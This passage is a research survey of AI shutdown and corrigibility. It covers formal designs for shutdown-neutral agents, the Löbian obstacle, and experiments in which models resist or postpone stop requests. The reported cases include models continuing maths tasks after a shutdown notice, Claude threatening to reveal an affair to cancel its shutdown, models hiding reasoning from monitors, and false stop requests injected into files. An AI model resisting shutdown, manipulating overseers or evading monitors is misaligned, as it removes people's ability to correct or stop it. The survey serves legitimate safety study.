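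*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramar build. It argues that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

These objections make n/(n + 1) a poor forecast for any real system, but the argument does not require all the goals to be equally likely. Suppose that training makes a goal that favours shutdown 100 times as likely as each of its nine counterparts. The agent would still avoid shutdown about 8 per cent of the time, which may be too often if one failure is irreversible. CoinRun also shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal when two goals fit its training. Finding out how often this happens with shutdown will require experiments on trained systems.

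Thornley doubts that developers could simply train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. Even if they penalised it for blocking the button and for every other trick they could think of, they might not know whether it had learned a general aversion or only to avoid those tricks. The aversion might also be too weak to resist a temptation much larger than any it met in training. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop.

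The theorems can still guide design, and Thornley mainly uses them for this. Anyone who is confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone must be at least as confident that it violates one of the theorems' conditions. An agent that respects requests would violate one, so designers who rely on this respect need evidence that their agent has it and will keep it when the stakes are high.

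## Designs for agents that accept shutdown

Designers can avoid Thornley's theorems by building agents that violate one of the assumptions, usually Completeness. If an agent satisfies Completeness and has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. People often violate Completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They still pick at random when the mint has chocolate chips, although they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. No set of utilities fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, whose utilities differ.

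### Lives of different lengths

A *trajectory* is one possible life of an agent, from the start to shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", and defines preference by behaviour alone. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

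The design would be useless if the agent also chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley answers that a capable agent is always uncertain whether resistance will work and whether people will switch it off if it does nothing, so both options carry some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one. Such an agent should behave like a customer who has no preference among ice cream flavours and so will not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel that decides which flavour they get for free. Thornley uses this principle, POST and a few conditions that competent agents should meet to prove *Neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives up anything it values to make one length of life more likely than another.

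Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down.

| | Chance of shutdown after one step | Paperclips in the short life | Paperclips in the long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column and resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the short lives with each other (1 against 0) and the long lives with each other (3 against 2), so it allows shutdown. It does so even though its goal is of no use to people, which is the case Thornley intends POST to be a backstop for.

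Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good at every length. With some further conditions Thornley derives a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y)

Here u_l(X) is the expected utility of X in a life of length l, and the sum runs over all possible lengths without including their probabilities. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later. Adding the earnings from a short life and a long one gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the first action and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. Designers can train it to give some lengths more weight than others. The agent then acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. It still avoids accidents, because "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal. A rubbish-collecting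 robot therefore waits for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown.

Neutrality guarantees good behaviour only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at one length of life and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, since resistance takes time and energy, but discusses exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button, which is a reason to have several buttons. Surviving an attempt to resist might also show the agent that it is powerful and can expect to make more paperclips. If the long life after resisting were worth 10, the sums would be 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

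In another exception, an agent will soon learn whether its next step would earn $3 or nothing. Before it finds out, it can build a robot that will fight shutdown only if the news is good. A larger share of the lives that reach the next step then contain good news, which raises their average value from $2.50 to $3.33, while shorter lives are worth $2 either way. The agent therefore builds the robot, much as an agent with utility indifference builds an arm to press its own button. If the robot costs $1, both averages drop by $1. Their sum is then $3.33, compared with $4.50 without the robot, so the agent doesn't build it. Designers can therefore defend against this manipulation by making it expensive.

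### Training an agent to toss a coin

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned POST into a training method and two measurements. Their agents collect coins on a small grid. In a typical grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or it can press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. If P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l, then

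NEUTRALITY = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

USEFULNESS = Σ P(l) · E[coins | l] / (most coins possible | l)

An agent that presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can then reach scores 1 on both neutrality and usefulness. If it always pressed the button instead, it would still score 1 on usefulness but 0 on neutrality.

The training method is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same grid many times and cannot remember its earlier runs. In run number i, a coin worth c earns

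λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where λ is a constant such as 0.9, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. Dividing by m makes the best short life worth as much as the best long one. If the agent has chosen the long life in all of the first ten runs, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or 1.69. With a memory, the agent would simply alternate. Without one, the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over a series of runs also has the highest possible neutrality and usefulness.

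They tested this with a simple learning method on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others with new designs.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
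| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gain in usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better than the DReST agents on the training grids but worse on new ones. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad option with early shutdown, and a good and a bad option with late shutdown. After training, both models chose the two good options almost equally often, even on new kinds of task. A harder test used 500 prompts in which a model could make late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every shutdown time.

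| | Before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying for a longer life | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of paying for a longer life | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

Training contained no choices of this kind, so the fall supports Thornley's claim that POST leads to Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence its shutdown, and Qwen would still do so in about three cases out of ten if it sampled its answers from these probabilities. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown when that would have improved its score at every length. It may have partly learned to avoid the subject of shutdown, which is safer than the opposite mistake but differs from neutrality. These results all come from multiple-choice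 questions, and nobody has yet reported DReST results for agents doing long tasks on a computer.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that an agent of this kind gives up anything it could gain by running for longer. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the second coin were worth 4,000, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time, and would average 2,001. It would still score the maximum of 1 on USEFULNESS, because that measure compares it only with agents that run for the same length of time. Thorstad likens this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off with the money. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

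Thornley had already described a similar failure. An agent that looks after its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance of shutdown before then is 1 per cent if it works honestly and 99 per cent if it steals. Honest work therefore earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it $1 better off whether it is shut down early or keeps running. Thornley answers that the agent will let people shut it down afterwards, so they can retrain it to care about the law and do the same for every other reckless habit they find.

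Thornley also denies that the agent reasons as badly as the tax-dodger. The tax-dodger prefers freedom to jail, while the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. The agent is therefore not inconsistent, but that does not help the user, who would have preferred the $100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test whether neutral agents are also useful in the ordinary sense.

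How much this matters probably depends on who controls how long the agent runs. If people decide when it stops, a neutral agent can plan and invest over long periods and lose little. The loss is large when the agent has to secure its own running time, or when its own carelessness is likely to get it switched off. Thorstad argues more broadly that nobody should accept such a loss without good evidence that agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

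POST also gives no safety guarantee about subagents, as a defender of the proposal concedes in the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*. The agent will build them if doing so looks worthwhile at every trajectory length. However, exact copies of the agent would also be neutral about length, and the agent would not use extra resources to hide what it was doing, so people would have a fair chance of noticing.

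### Safety terms that the task cannot outbid

Thornley removes the agent's interest in how long it runs and otherwise leaves its goal alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds obedience into the goal and gives it enough weight to override any task. The agent has five utility functions, or heads, and maximises their weighted sum. The weights below are an example.

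| Head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 100 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | 70 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 60 |
| Low impact | From 0 down to −1, as it changes more of what other goals depend on, such as the power supply | 50 |
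| Task | Between −10 and 10 | 1 |

Nayebi first analyses an off-switch game in which the assistant can also send messages. The assistant scores points on several weighted goals, including deference. In one example, an assistant that acts without waiting loses 2 × 100 = 200 points on deference and gains at most 190 points elsewhere (120 on truthfulness, 50 on impact and 20 on the task), so it waits. Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task only within those limits.

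This result, unlike the original off-switch argument, does not depend on the person being rational or well informed. That is a strength, but it also means the assistant would wait for a toddler's permission as readily as for an engineer's. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, it would always ask, which is the best policy only if it can also tell the person which code it has. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone does not make an agent beneficial, and that the conditions of vigilance and caution from *Human Control* must also hold.

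A real system would have to learn these heads from data. For a single step, Nayebi proves that

P(failure) ≤ C · (ε_plan + 4ε_model)

where ε_plan is the utility the agent loses through imperfect planning, ε_model is the largest error in its learned total utility, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are wider. In the example, each failure to wait costs at least 10 points. An agent whose errors cost it no more than half a point on average will therefore fail to wait at most 5 per cent of the time. Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps and to agents that create other agents, again with a limit on the probability of failure.

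The difficulty is in ε_model, the largest error over every possible course of events. Testing can show that a learned truthfulness score works on familiar cases, but it provides much less evidence about strange ones, and a capable agent searching for high scores may well find the strange ones. Nayebi fairly describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine learning task of covering enough data and generalising from it, but the network in the tank parable failed at that same task.

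Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check that an agent will always obey people after a hacker has modified it. No algorithm can do this for every possible agent. An agent could, for example, run some program in the background and disobey only if the program finishes. The checker would then have to decide whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Nayebi shows that a randomised algorithm can efficiently check whether an agent will obey for a fixed number of steps. Developers could also still verify a particular agent that they had designed to be easy to check.

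### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that POST can reduce performance and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson's alternative starts from nearly any goal and changes how designers reward the agent, so that it accepts changes to that goal, including shutdown, without performing worse in the meantime.

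Hudson illustrates this with a grid in which an agent must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button off the direct route disables such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the tile triggers a request half the time, and the detour to the button subtracts 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
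| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The designers first let the agent refuse requests at no cost, which makes the detour pointless. They then reward each action at once with the total that the agent would have expected under its original goal if it had taken that action and refused. Finally, they add a small bonus δ (here 0.1) for accepting:

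R(action, accept or refuse) = Q(action, refuse) + δ if it accepts

Q is the expected total under the original goal. As in MONA, the agent considers only this immediate reward, but the reward comes from its own prediction rather than an overseer's approval. It goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. If designers rewarded it for actually shutting down, it would keep crossing the tile that can trigger a request until one came.

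Hudson proves that this works for every goal that places no value on which goal the agent itself has. The transformed agent's best actions are the same as they would be if its goal were certain to survive every update. Until the first request arrives, it also achieves the original goal as well as an agent still pursuing that goal would. The second result assumes that two agents taking the same action get the same outcome, which would be false if people treated an agent differently because of its goal.

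In Hudson's grid experiments, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, and the transformation prevented this. When Hudson described the transformed goal to language models in their prompts, the models were far less likely to disguise their written reasoning to stop a monitor from catching them and shutting them down. This shows that models can follow such a goal when it is in the prompt, but training a model to have the goal is a separate problem.

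Hudson also notes that the construction gives an agent no incentive against blocking updates if it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the update channel sets the agent back at least slightly. The building-site agent from the discussion of utility indifference would still write the software that ignores commands, because the transformed reward values its options as if no shutdown will happen. Hudson extends the construction to agents that create other agents, but the extension assumes that designers can identify the actions that would create incorrigible ones. The agent will keep people well informed and make sure that a sudden stop does no damage only if its original goal gives it reason to.

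### An agent that wants to stop

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and having it do useful work as a means to that end. For example, operators might promise to switch off a programming agent once its code passes their tests. Such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown or to gather resources for a long future.

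An agent that wants to be shut down might alarm people on purpose, as in the second theorem of Soares and colleagues. If its work takes a day and a credible threat would get it switched off in a minute, it may prefer to make the threat. The operators then have to choose between rewarding the threat and leaving a dangerous agent running. Goldstein and Robinson see some benefit in this behaviour, because an agent that misbehaves in order to be stopped reveals a dangerous ability and then stops. This is reassuring if the first misbehaviour is mild. A very capable agent might instead do whatever would frighten people most, and it would have a reason to make sure nobody could restart it.

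### The designs against the requirements of 2015

Nayebi, Hudson, and Goldstein and Robinson each specify an objective, and their arguments apply only to a system that has adopted it. Thornley's argument applies even if the agent's goal is wrong, as in the paperclip example, provided that training has made the agent neutral. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to teach than good values, because trainers can directly observe how long the agent runs before shutdown and because simple conditions tend to generalise well. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether neutrality generalises better than the alternatives.

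| | POST | Separate heads | Corrigibility transformation | Shutdown-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down when told | Yes, if resisting has a cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does not prevent the instruction | Yes, if preventing it has a cost | Yes | Yes, if preventing it has a cost | Yes |
| 3. Does not provoke the instruction | Yes, if provoking it has a cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4. Builds only obedient successors | No guarantee | Yes, with a limited chance of failure | Only with an extension | No guarantee |
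| 5. Otherwise pursues its normal goal | Yes, but ignores effects on its own lifespan | Only within the limits of the four safety heads | Yes | Only as a means to shutdown |
| Assumes the trained system has the stated objective | No, but it must be neutral | Yes | Yes | Yes |

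## What current models do when told to stop

Most of the designs above specify an objective and prove what an agent with that objective would do. Developers can also use examples and feedback to teach corrigibility as a disposition, like honesty in a person. No theorem guarantees that a model will keep this disposition. Support for this approach comes from an argument that a roughly corrigible system tends to become more corrigible, and from tests of what trained models do when told to stop.

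### A slope towards correction

In 2017, Christiano used "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argued that an act-based agent would switch off because its overseer wants it to, without needing new evidence or carefully balanced utility functions. He expected machines to predict that wish easily, and more capable machines to predict it better.

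An agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals is fragile, since a slight difference between their goals makes them adversaries. It will also build successors that share its distorted goals. But an agent that roughly knows what its overseer wants knows that the overseer would like it to understand those wants better. Many starting points therefore lead towards the same place, which Christiano calls a broad *basin of attraction*. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

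Suppose a system begins with eight errors about what its overseer wants, and each redesign adds one. If the system protects its errors, it has 18 after ten redesigns. If it helps people remove half of its existing errors at each redesign, the number falls to 5, then 3.5, and levels off at about 2.

Yudkowsky doubts that training will make an AI corrigible, or that an AI that accepts correction at first will keep doing so as it becomes more capable. He thinks corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values, but that training on labelled examples is unlikely to find it, because almost any effective way of thinking leads away from deference. He imagines people raised to defer to an alien that eats babies. However much they respected it, thinking harder about their own values would not give them reasons to defer. A machine might likewise accept correction while it is less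 capable than people and stop once it can think its principles through. Yudkowsky therefore wants a form of corrigibility simple enough for people to formalise and check.

Christiano replied that deference would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a principle the agent examines and might reject. He conceded that a learned disposition can fail in unfamiliar situations. His main remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for situations where the system fails and train it on them.

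*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that this remedy will stop working. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm in ten years' time. The builders can fix the leaks they find on the lake, but to prepare for the storm they need a theory of how the ocean differs. Similarly, developers can usually remove a bad behaviour by training against examples of it, but this may only teach the system to pass the test. The equivalent of the storm comes after the system has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about its aims.

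If a quarter of the new errors in the example escape every test, the detectable errors still level off at about 1.5, but after 40 redesigns the system has ten that no test can detect. The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail. It bases that estimate on imagined ways that hidden faults could arise, and notes that this may exaggerate the risk. Still, the argument shows that passing more tests is little evidence about faults that appear only under conditions nobody can test.

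The motive behind good behaviour matters too. *Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (Byrnes, 2021) describes three motives for being helpful, all of which could produce the same behaviour in an ordinary test. Someone who wants praise will deceive others if there is no chance of getting caught. Someone who likes to see others happy will deceive them if that makes them happier. Someone who dislikes being manipulative will avoid deception in both cases, and Byrnes would want a machine to have this motive. He did not know how to instil it, because a system that learns to dislike videos of Alice manipulating Bob may not apply the lesson to itself.

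### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes making corrigibility an AI system's sole aim. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes a model whose overriding objective is to empower a designated person to guide and correct it. If that person asks for coffee, the system checks that it has understood the request and that the cup will not burn anyone, then brings the coffee. Its only reason to serve coffee is that the person asked. Harms thinks that if developers add other goals, the system will have reasons to protect those goals from correction, and those reasons may eventually outweigh its corrigibility.

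The drawback is that the system has no ethics of its own. If the person in charge ordered a biological weapon, the system would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then build it. Harms thinks misuse is probably the proposal's greatest flaw.

Harms also tried to define the goal mathematically, as giving a person power, and later found a serious mistake. In simplified form, the definition was

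power = E[v(outcome) | order from v] − E[v(outcome) | order from v′]

Here v′ stands for the person's own values and v for another set of values, both chosen at random, and v(outcome) is how good the outcome is according to v. The first term describes a hypothetical order that does not come from the person's own values, and the second is a baseline in which the order does.

Suppose each set of values is equally likely to favour tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a ruined world −10. An agent that always brings what the person orders scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Another agent obeys orders that clash with the person's values and ruins the world when they match. It scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, because ruining the baseline raises its score. Real orders usually match people's values, so an agent maximising this formula would ruin the world. Harms has discarded the formula but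 still favours the strategy. He also now accepts that making a system slightly more corrigible might require a completely different design, a difficulty the basin metaphor hides. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that essentially no experiments had tested the proposal.

Developers have made corrigibility one goal among several. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, and should generally put this above its other values. It may object openly and decline to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not resist through lies or sabotage. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue self-preservation or shutdown evasion as ends in themselves. A model may also keep working after being told to stop because its user gave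 it a task. The Spec handles such conflicts by ranking instructions according to who gave them.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models resist a shutdown that would stop them finishing a task. As Thorstad reports, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

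An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the researchers added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs under each condition. It used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first.

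| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown overrides everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task is complete | 100% |

The instructions that worked for Gemini also worked in 500 runs each with o3 and o4-mini. The investigators concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, and Gemini's written reasoning supported this. When it was told to allow shutdown and failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least save its progress.

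Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single maths task, that the task involved no significant harm, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment. However, Google DeepMind did not test that model, Grok 4. Even for the models it did test, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The investigators say that resistance could return in a different version of the task.

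### Sixty-three thousand requests

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown during more ordinary work in *ShutdownMod*. They took recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The request gave one of six reasons, such as an emergency elsewhere or a cancelled task. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten cut points.

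When told to stop, models postponed, refused or kept working in 0.8 per cent of responses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs in real software. The figure was 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a set of recorded sessions with real developers. Some other responses contained no clear decision, for instance because they were empty or malformed. With these included, the models failed to stop in 3.2, 9.7 and 3.3 per cent of tests, respectively.

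Biyani and colleagues also sent unsigned requests and hid false requests in files and database query results that the agents read. Stopping in response to a false request is a mistake. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Postponed, refused or kept working (signed) | Did not stop (signed) | Did not stop (unsigned) | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
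| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The researchers compare the first column with the third, which overstates the effect of removing signatures because they also counted unclear responses to unsigned requests as non-compliance. The second and third columns use the same standard, and six of the seven models still stopped less often without a signature, while DeepSeek stopped more often.

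Biyani and colleagues note that the models most likely to obey genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a false one. Gemini, Grok and GPT fit this pattern, and so does Qwen at the other extreme. But every false request used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer. When a genuine unsigned request used that wording, Kimi and DeepSeek always stopped and Fable stopped 96 per cent of the time, yet all three rarely obeyed the false ones. At least with this wording, then, a model can obey most genuine requests and reject most false ones, perhaps by noticing where the request appears.

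On SWE-chat, in 61 per cent of the responses where a model postponed, refused or kept working, it had already checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. Another AI model sorted all of these responses by the reason they gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 8% | 39% | 21% |
| The task comes first | 12% | 22% | 26% |
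| The work is nearly finished | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| No reason | 52% | 24% | 9% |

On Terminal-Bench 2, most of the responses that called a request to stop suspicious came from Qwen, which rarely checked the signature before dismissing a request. Qwen's non-compliance rate there fell from 22 per cent near the start of a recording to 3 per cent near the end, largely because it stopped calling the requests suspicious. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent over a recording, partly because models more often said they were nearly done. When Kimi was told to stop because the budget was running out, it sometimes took this as a reason to work faster.

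Some of these failures are only slips. In almost half of the failures after a plain "stop now" on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Others look more like a real preference for finishing, especially when the model had verified the request. Even then, the instructions offered postponement and refusal as options and did not say that stopping took priority over the task, whereas Google DeepMind's clearest instructions did.

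### Unclear instructions or a wish to continue

A reader of Google DeepMind's report objected that "unclear instructions" and "instrumental incentive" are compatible explanations. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems follows the reasoning Omohundro described. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators answered that trying to finish the current task differs from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of the latter. A Palisade researcher agreed that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete tasks.

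Both sides can therefore accept the same account of these runs, but they disagree about what will happen as models take on longer tasks. One side expects training on such tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning. The experiments cannot settle this because they tested each model at only one stage. For an operator, whether the agent stops matters more than why it fails to. A model that ignores an order because it misunderstands its priorities can still do damage, although better instructions are more likely to help in that case.

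To test whether a model wants to keep running as an end in itself, researchers need situations in which finishing an assigned task does not explain its behaviour. Google DeepMind ran one such test, in which shutdown came after the task, and all three models complied. In another, University of California researchers found that models sometimes acted to preserve other models. According to Fortune (2026), this happened more often when the models knew there were other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be imitating human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival, but either could make it resist an order to shut down a different system.

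Researchers also need to test what a model does before anyone asks it to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would look perfectly obedient in the tests by Biyani and colleagues. Thorstad describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

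Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. In 89 per cent of the runs in which Gemini was told to allow shutdown but did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each of the study's transcripts came from a test. The estimates averaged about 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which was close to the 0.81 that the same models gave to real conversations. These estimates do not show whether the tested models believed they were being tested.

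Every task in *ShutdownMod* also came from the model's instructions, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal during training. Biyani and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have such goals.

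## Reflective agents: reasoning about oneself and one's successors

Each shutdown test examines one fixed model. An AI system that rewrites its own code or designs its replacement also affects whether people can stop the system that runs next, so Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to build only corrigible successors. To do that, the agent has to judge a successor that may be more capable than itself. Christiano's approval-directed agent would keep or change its design according to what its overseer approved. MIRI wanted to know how an agent could make this judgment soundly by itself. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe the task as ensuring that the first agent reasons reliably about its future versions.

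In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone's software obeys certain rules of engagement, but nobody could list beforehand the strategies that an artificial general would invent while running a whole war. A parent agent likewise can't predict everything a smarter successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Vingean principle* in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its particular actions.

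People can sometimes justify trusting a reasoner whose actions they cannot predict. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified their belief that it would try to win. Unlike those programmers, an agent that builds a successor must justify trusting a reasoner that works the same way it does. In formal logic, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this.

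### The Löbian obstacle

Soares and Fallenstein begin with formal logic because engineers use it when they need very high confidence, as with autopilot software. Imagine an agent that takes an action only if a theory T proves that the action is safe. T is a set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It can read the successor's code, so it can prove that

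the successor takes action b only if T proves "b is safe".

But it needs to know that

the successor takes action b only if b is safe.

To get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", the agent needs T to prove that the first implies the second. If □φ means "T proves φ", the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ, where φ is "b is safe". Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only if T also proves φ, so this requirement is stronger than it looks for an agent that already acts on T's proofs.

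The argument uses a sentence L that means "if T proves this sentence, then φ", or L ↔ (□L → φ).

1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → φ, because that is what L means.
2. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because it can check the proof.
3. From these two results T can derive φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 3, this gives □L → φ.
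5. But □L → φ is just L, so T has proved L. It can check this proof too, which gives □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

This holds for any φ. If φ is "opening the dam is safe", T proves that opening the dam is safe. If φ is "0 = 1", T is inconsistent and proves everything. The *Löbian obstacle* is therefore that an agent whose theory proves that everything it proves is true would approve any action, while an agent whose theory does not prove this cannot approve a successor like itself.

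The obstacle concerns proofs that the agent has not seen. By the Vingean principle, an agent cannot look at all of a smarter successor's proofs in advance. The obstacle does not stop the agent from acting on a proof it has found, because it then has the conclusion as well.

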